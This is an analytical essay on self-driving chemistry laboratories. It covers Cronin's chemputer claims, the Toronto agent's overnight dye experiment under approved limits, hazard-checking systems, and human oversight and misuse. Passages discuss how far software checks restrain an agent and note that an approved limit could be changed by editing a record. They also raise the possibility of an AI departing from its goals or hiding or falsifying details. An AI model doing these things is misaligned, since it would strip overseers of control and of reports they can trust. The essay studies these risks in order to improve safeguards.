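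The proof is weaker than it sounds. Cronin and colleagues define a target molecule partly as one that is "accessible by chemputation", which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The induction also assumes that a suitable precursor and reaction exist, and finding them is much of the work of synthetic chemistry. Even with these assumptions, the proof shows only that a very small amount of product can be made. The paper puts φ at no more than about 10⁸ molecules, while 50 milligrams of diphenhydramine contains about 10²⁰, a trillion times as many.

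Gahler and colleagues offer a different argument, based on Turing completeness. A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. They showed that XDL qualifies by having a chemputer add 5 and 3 in binary, using vials of coloured liquid as its memory. This clever demonstration shows that XDL can express any sequence of decisions, but Turing completeness doesn't enable a machine to do chemistry, since laptops are Turing complete too. The journal version of *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, from January 2026, concludes more modestly that a chemputer can in principle run any known synthesis that XDL can express, if the robot has the right hardware and the steps are within safe limits. That seems right, and such a machine would be valuable even without the stronger claim to universality.

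The practical evidence is 117 syntheses that Cronin's group has run, at temperatures from −45 °C to 140 °C. Program length grew roughly in proportion to the number of reactions, so a long synthesis doesn't need an unmanageable amount of code. But the overall yield falls with each added step, because the yields of the steps multiply. One of Mehr's compounds took five steps with an average yield of 75%, for an overall yield of 23%. Ten steps at that rate would leave about 6%.

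Cronin and colleagues acknowledge many of the engineering problems. A machine that can reconfigure itself for any reaction is hard to build, and small, precise equipment is hard to reconcile with large batches. Many reactions are still poorly understood. Solids need a separate module, and Pagel and colleagues list the purification of unknown mixtures among the unsolved problems. The whole proof depends on error correction. Leonov's sensors could catch some faults, but much of the error correction in the 2026 paper is still a plan, described in the future tense. Chemical errors are also harder to undo than computing errors. A computer can restore a corrupted file from a copy, but a robot that has ruined a batch can go back a step only if it kept some of the earlier material.

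In an undated Foresight Institute talk, *The First Programmable Turing Complete Chemical Computer*, Cronin estimated that the machine could do 95% of organic synthesis with the right components. This is a better claim to debate than universality because researchers could test it by running a few hundred randomly chosen published procedures and counting the failures.

### Safety

The January 2026 paper also says that autonomy makes chemistry safer by reducing the risk of accidents. Its example is a "watchdog" routine. If a reactor's temperature goes outside the expected range, the system pauses, then restarts and retests the temperature controller, and calls the operator if that doesn't work. This is a good argument for sensors, because a person watching a reaction all night would get tired. But the routine covers only faults that somebody anticipated, and instruments can fail without reporting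 an error, as some did during the development of Toronto's self-building system.

The argument covers accidents but not misuse. The three checks that Pagel and colleagues describe test whether a robot can run a program correctly, not whether anyone should make the product. Portable code makes this gap more important, because anyone with a suitable robot can run the program.

### Where Cronin and Aspuru-Guzik differ

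Cronin and Aspuru-Guzik both want machines to run experiments and use the results to choose the next ones, and both put checks between a language model and the equipment. In the November 2026 dye experiment, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues had software validate each of the agent's requests before it reached the instrument, and they cite the chemputer and XDL as part of the groundwork for such systems. Cronin and colleagues cite the international search for laser materials among the collaborations that have used XDL. Oddly, they also cite it among the projects that encode chemistry from the hardware up, so the two approaches may be less distinct than they suggest.

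Cronin and Aspuru-Guzik disagree mostly about the bottleneck. Cronin thinks it is making molecules, and his solution is a standard that works everywhere. Aspuru-Guzik's paper concentrates on the step from analysing results to designing the next experiment. It also says that putting these systems into practice "remains chemistry-specific", because connecting instruments, procedures and data takes a lot of engineering beyond automating a written protocol. XDL doesn't remove that work, because someone still has to write the software that turns its steps into commands for each new robot. Pagel's agents also found enough unsupported operations to suggest 26 additions to the language.

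Robots have already run experiments autonomously without a common language. Liverpool's mobile robot, which Cronin and colleagues put in the hardware-up group, found its photocatalysts this way. If AI agents get good at writing control software for whatever equipment a laboratory owns, as the Toronto system has started to do, laboratories will have even less need for a standard just to operate their robots. Cronin's case is stronger for sharing results. A routine written for one laboratory's robot arm is little use to a laboratory with a different arm, but an XDL file describes the chemistry in terms that both could use.

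## How much human control the researchers want

Aspuru-Guzik is enthusiastic about self-driving laboratories, but in 2019 he told Communications of the ACM that he was "very suspicious of the ultimate fully autonomous robot scientist." He said AI was very good only at constrained tasks such as chess and Go. He expected the scientist of the future to be a cyborg, with human and robot "melded together."

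That reason has weakened, because AI agents have now chosen a research question in quantum physics and tested their own answer to it. Aspuru-Guzik's forecast has changed too. In *From Alchemy to AIchemy* (2026), he writes that by 2050 AI systems may match or surpass people at forming hypotheses and designing experiments, and may run the experiments themselves. He calls these systems androids, because they would have no human part. His main worry about them in the essay is that their energy use could damage ecosystems.

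For now, he is asking for much less. The same essay describes connecting his group's computational chemistry agent, El Agente, to real laboratories as meticulous work, because the team has to consider every possible safety guardrail. Felix Strieth-Kalthoff, who worked with him on the search for laser materials, also prefers people and AI to design experiments together. His argument is more about usefulness than safety, since he considers this the most direct route to impact in real laboratories (Strieth-Kalthoff, 2025).

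### The comparison with self-driving cars

King points out that a wrong command in a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard, whereas a false sentence from a language model is merely undesirable. Leong, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues compare self-driving laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies in *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry* in 2025. They are concerned about accidents, from near misses to catastrophic failures, and think safety becomes more pressing as laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. They ask researchers to make safety a top priority and to build in safeguards.

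Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded LabOS and MedOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that autonomous vehicles crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers in the same environment. The comparison is encouraging, but chemical reactions differ from one another much more than miles of road do. Safely running a thousand dye reactions is little evidence that a laboratory can handle a reaction that gives off a toxic gas.

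### The Toronto experiment

The November 2026 dye experiment illustrates the control these researchers have in mind. Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues gave an agent access to a plate with 28 small wells, 24 holding different reaction conditions and four serving as controls. The agent drafted campaign limits from a researcher's requirements. These covered the goal, the measure of success, the method, the sample volume, the number of measurements and the wells it could use. The researcher approved the limits and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. After that, the agent did not need permission for each measurement.

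| Decision or task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing which oxidants to compare | The agent proposed them; chemists reviewed the design |
| Preparing the plate | People |
| Setting the campaign limits | The agent drafted them; a researcher approved them |
| Allowing the agent to use the instrument | A researcher |
| Measuring every well instead of a selection | A researcher |
| Ordering the measurements and choosing repeats | The agent |
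| Interpreting the results | The agent; chemists checked its readings |

The agent made 465 tool calls, including calls to read data, run analyses and request measurements. The laboratory's software rejected or deferred 12 requests. At one point the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells for measurement and analysing 16 results.

Only one of the 12 refusals was about permission. The agent requested a measurement before the researcher had switched on its access, and when the software refused, the agent posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 refusals were more routine, such as a full queue or a request for a well that was already queued. The agent never tried to use a forbidden method or exceed its budget, so the experiment shows that it could work overnight within its limits but provides little evidence of how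 well those limits would restrain an agent that tried to break them.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record. It did no harm, but it showed that the campaign's limits could be changed without approval by editing that record.

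Tobias and Wahab had asked in 2025 for strict barriers against changing plans or code after a person approves them. The self-building system in Toronto had such a barrier for its quantum-dot experiment. Bai and colleagues had the system record a digital fingerprint of the reviewed instructions, and the software that passed commands to the liquid-handling robot would reject any altered version.

The limits also affected how the agent searched. In the simulation with archived data, it targeted the most informative wells when its measurement budget was tight. When it had enough measurements for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one on its 21st measurement. That was a single run, but it suggests that setting a measurement budget is a scientific decision as well as a safety one.

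Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues acknowledge what they did not test. Nobody used the emergency stop. People prepared the plate, so the agent did not decide which chemicals to mix during the experiment. The software checked whether a request was within the limits and whether the instrument was free, but not whether the chemistry was dangerous.

### Checking for hazards

To fill that last gap, they suggest using El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues described in June 2026. It could assess an experiment's hazards before a researcher approves the campaign limits. That seems the right time, because no one has mixed anything yet and the researcher can still change the plan.

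Aspuru-Guzik and Varinia Bernales, who worked on both projects, also wrote a 2026 article in *Chem*, "Building trust infrastructure for agentic experimental science beyond fragile eloquence". The Toronto study cites it in arguing that agents need safety controls as well as flexibility. The title fits the Toronto design, in which an agent cannot get a request past the checks by explaining it fluently.

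Some systems already check the chemistry. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes one that tries each plan in a digital twin and rejects any that would overfill a container, crash the robot or combine chemicals that could react dangerously. The system draws on a safety framework that Zhang, Que and colleagues proposed in *Safe-SDL* (2026). Such rules are easiest to write for combinations that chemists already know are dangerous, and they help less with new reactions, which discovery laboratories are often looking for.

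Bai and colleagues try to find hazards that nobody has listed. Their AI agents imagine dangerous scenarios, test them in simulation and propose safety rules for later plans. In the real laboratory, robots have speed limits and stop when their force sensors detect unexpected contact. An operator can also stop the whole experiment from a separate control. The simulation mostly represents the shape, position and movement of equipment, so the agents are probably better at finding collision risks than toxic gas risks.

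Another approach is to monitor the laboratory itself. *Chemist Eye* (2026) describes a vision-language model that looks for hazards, sounds warnings and messages staff. In tests with data from a laboratory with three mobile robots, its hazard-spotting performance reached 88%, which would make it a useful addition to human monitoring but not a replacement for it.

### Approving what people cannot follow

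Many of these designs rely on a human in the loop, a person who must approve, guide or be able to stop the system. Da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) object in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* that this doesn't help much if the person can't tell what they are approving. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automation leaves people to handle rare, serious failures while taking away the practice they need to do it well. A young chemist who has always worked with robots, for example, may not know how a pipette feels when something is wrong.

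The Toronto arrangement has this problem because it deliberately leaves the researcher with only the exceptional decisions. Tobias and Wahab want closer supervision, in which a responsible person approves all experimental plans and code. They suggest symbols and short plain-language summaries to make that easier. But a person who has to approve every step of a long experiment may soon do so out of habit. It is easier to be careful when approving clear limits once, provided the limits cover what could go wrong.

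Da Silva and colleagues' main example is the A-Lab, where outside chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop found errors that the automated analysis had missed. They re-examined the results after publication, so the episode supports independent checking more than human approval of each experiment. The perspective's evidence for good oversight is also weak. One of its two success stories cites a paper with the same title and authors as the original A-Lab paper, so the perspective seems to use the same study as an example of both failure and success.

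Several of their remedies would encourage independent checking. They want researchers on high-stakes projects to register their models, training data and validation plans in advance, as those running clinical trials do. Journals would need reviewers who understand AI, and funders could require applicants to explain how humans will oversee the work.

Better records would help too. The system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* reconstructs each run by lining up the code with video and a history of every well, so a scientist can go back to a suspicious step. This helps people see what a machine did, though not necessarily why. Records also don't give people practical experience. Tobias and Wahab want funders to keep supporting education and training, but that will address Bainbridge's problem only if students still do some experiments by hand.

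### Safeguards before autonomy

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2024) argued in *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* that researchers should put safeguards ahead of making scientific agents more powerful. They proposed training and licences for users, audits of usage logs, agents that recognise risks better, and closer oversight of the tools agents use.

Researchers have since built safeguards and more autonomous agents at the same time. Nanowerk (2025) describes SciGuard, which checks requests to chemistry models against guidelines, safety databases and regulations, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Safe-SDL and El Agente Seguro followed in 2026. By November of that year, an agent in Toronto could also run an instrument overnight. The new safeguards are mostly technical, while licensing users would depend on governments or professional bodies.

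One reason not to wait for complete safeguards is that people often discover what is missing by using a system. The Toronto team found the gap in its approval process this way, while studying a known reaction in wells that each held a fifth of a millilitre. Learning this way was fairly low-risk, but it would not have been if the experiment had been making something highly toxic. Tang and colleagues' order therefore seems right for hazardous work but too strict for a small plate of dyes. The untested emergency stop is harder to excuse, because the team could have tested it without giving the agent any more freedom.

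### Who sets the goals

Cong thinks a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. In Cong's view, people should set the objectives and constraints, interpret the results and decide which risks are acceptable, while AI handles routine execution. Cong also recommends telling agents to get human approval for any action not explicitly in the protocol.

Cong's position is closer to Aspuru-Guzik's than it sounds. Cong wants people to choose the destination without always doing the driving, and Aspuru-Guzik made almost the same comparison in 2019. They differ more over how much interpretation to leave to AI. Cong worries that an AI left to interpret everything will start making things up, while the Toronto agent did much of the interpreting itself.

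Connor Coley, who builds autonomous chemistry systems at MIT, also sees goals as a human job. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) calls today's best laboratories "fenced-in explorers" because they can only generate hypotheses they have the equipment to test. Coley expects better laboratories to free scientists to concentrate on the goals, ethics and starting assumptions of research. analytica-world's *Not humans or robots, but humans and robots* (2025) reports on a perspective from the Fritz Haber Institute about the human role in catalysis laboratories.

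The strongest of the two reasons for people to set the goals is that somebody has to answer for the consequences. The other, that machines can't set goals, gets weaker as machines improve. Tobias and Wahab point out that no legal system holds machines liable for damages, so they want responsibility to stay with the people who use or create a laboratory. A person could accept that responsibility for a goal an AI had suggested, as long as they understood the goal and were free to reject it.

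Patent law may give companies another reason to want people more closely involved. Tobias and Wahab wrote in 2025 that the major patent offices recognised only human inventors, and that in the United States a person had to contribute significantly to every claim in a patent. A chemist who gives a machine a target and comes back weeks later to a new molecule may not have done enough to qualify as its inventor.

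### When the person in the loop means harm

Human approval prevents accidents partly because the person giving it wants the experiment to go safely. It offers no protection if that person intends harm. In 2022, drug-discovery researchers warned that automated synthesis could complete the design-make-test cycle for toxins as well as medicines, perhaps without involving anyone who would refuse. This is a dual-use problem, meaning a tool made for good purposes could also be used for harm.

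The field has written more about accidents than about misuse. Leong and colleagues present their perspective as a response to potential accidents, and the Toronto checks deal with routine operation. Da Silva and colleagues describe four safety projects for self-driving laboratories, all mainly in terms of hazards during experiments. Cronin's group checks whether a robot can run a program correctly, which doesn't settle whether anyone should make the product. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, treat malicious use and unintended harm as separate problems that need different safeguards.

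Tobias and Wahab regard preventing accidents in self-driving laboratories as a fairly small extension of ordinary laboratory safety, especially in chemistry, where small quantities limit the damage. Biology is different because organisms can reproduce after they escape. On security, they ask whether someone could break into a laboratory's software and change its goals, or whether an AI could depart from those goals on its own.

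A cloud laboratory's remote customers cannot easily see that something is going wrong and step in, and the distance may make the laboratory more attractive to saboteurs. If one central AI ran experiments for many customers, a single security failure could affect all of them. Even so, Tobias and Wahab expect commercial cloud laboratories to guard against misuse better than unattended or remotely accessible private ones, if only because the companies want to stay in business. Coscientist's developers also considered fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines simply connected to the internet.

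An operator who monitors orders can refuse one even when the customer has approved it. Tobias and Wahab want operators to have alarms for unauthorised access and unexpected hazardous materials, and a supervisor who can stop any experiment. They also want operators to report evidence of malicious behaviour to the authorities, including attempts by an AI to hide or falsify details. They think authorities could make technical safeguards compulsory if the safeguards prove useful. They say less about vetting customers, which Tang and colleagues' licences would partly cover.

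The main counter-argument is that turning a harmful design into a harmful product would still require the materials, the skill to work with them and a way around the controls on their supply. Cong similarly argues that an AI acting on its own would still need a human accomplice to manufacture and release anything physical. But Cong also sees progress in connecting AI to laboratories, and worries that people are doing it without understanding the risks.

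Autonomous laboratories probably weaken the skill barrier to misuse more than any other barrier, because they are meant to do work that now takes trained people. Coscientist's developers warned that their system significantly lowered the barrier for malicious users with little knowledge, and self-building laboratories could also reduce the need for engineering skill. Some skill is still needed, because robots struggle with powders and people still prepare many of the chemicals. Supply controls should remain more effective, because robots need starting materials just as chemists do. As skill becomes less of an obstacle, more of the protection will have to come from suppliers refusing sales and laboratory operators refusing experiments.
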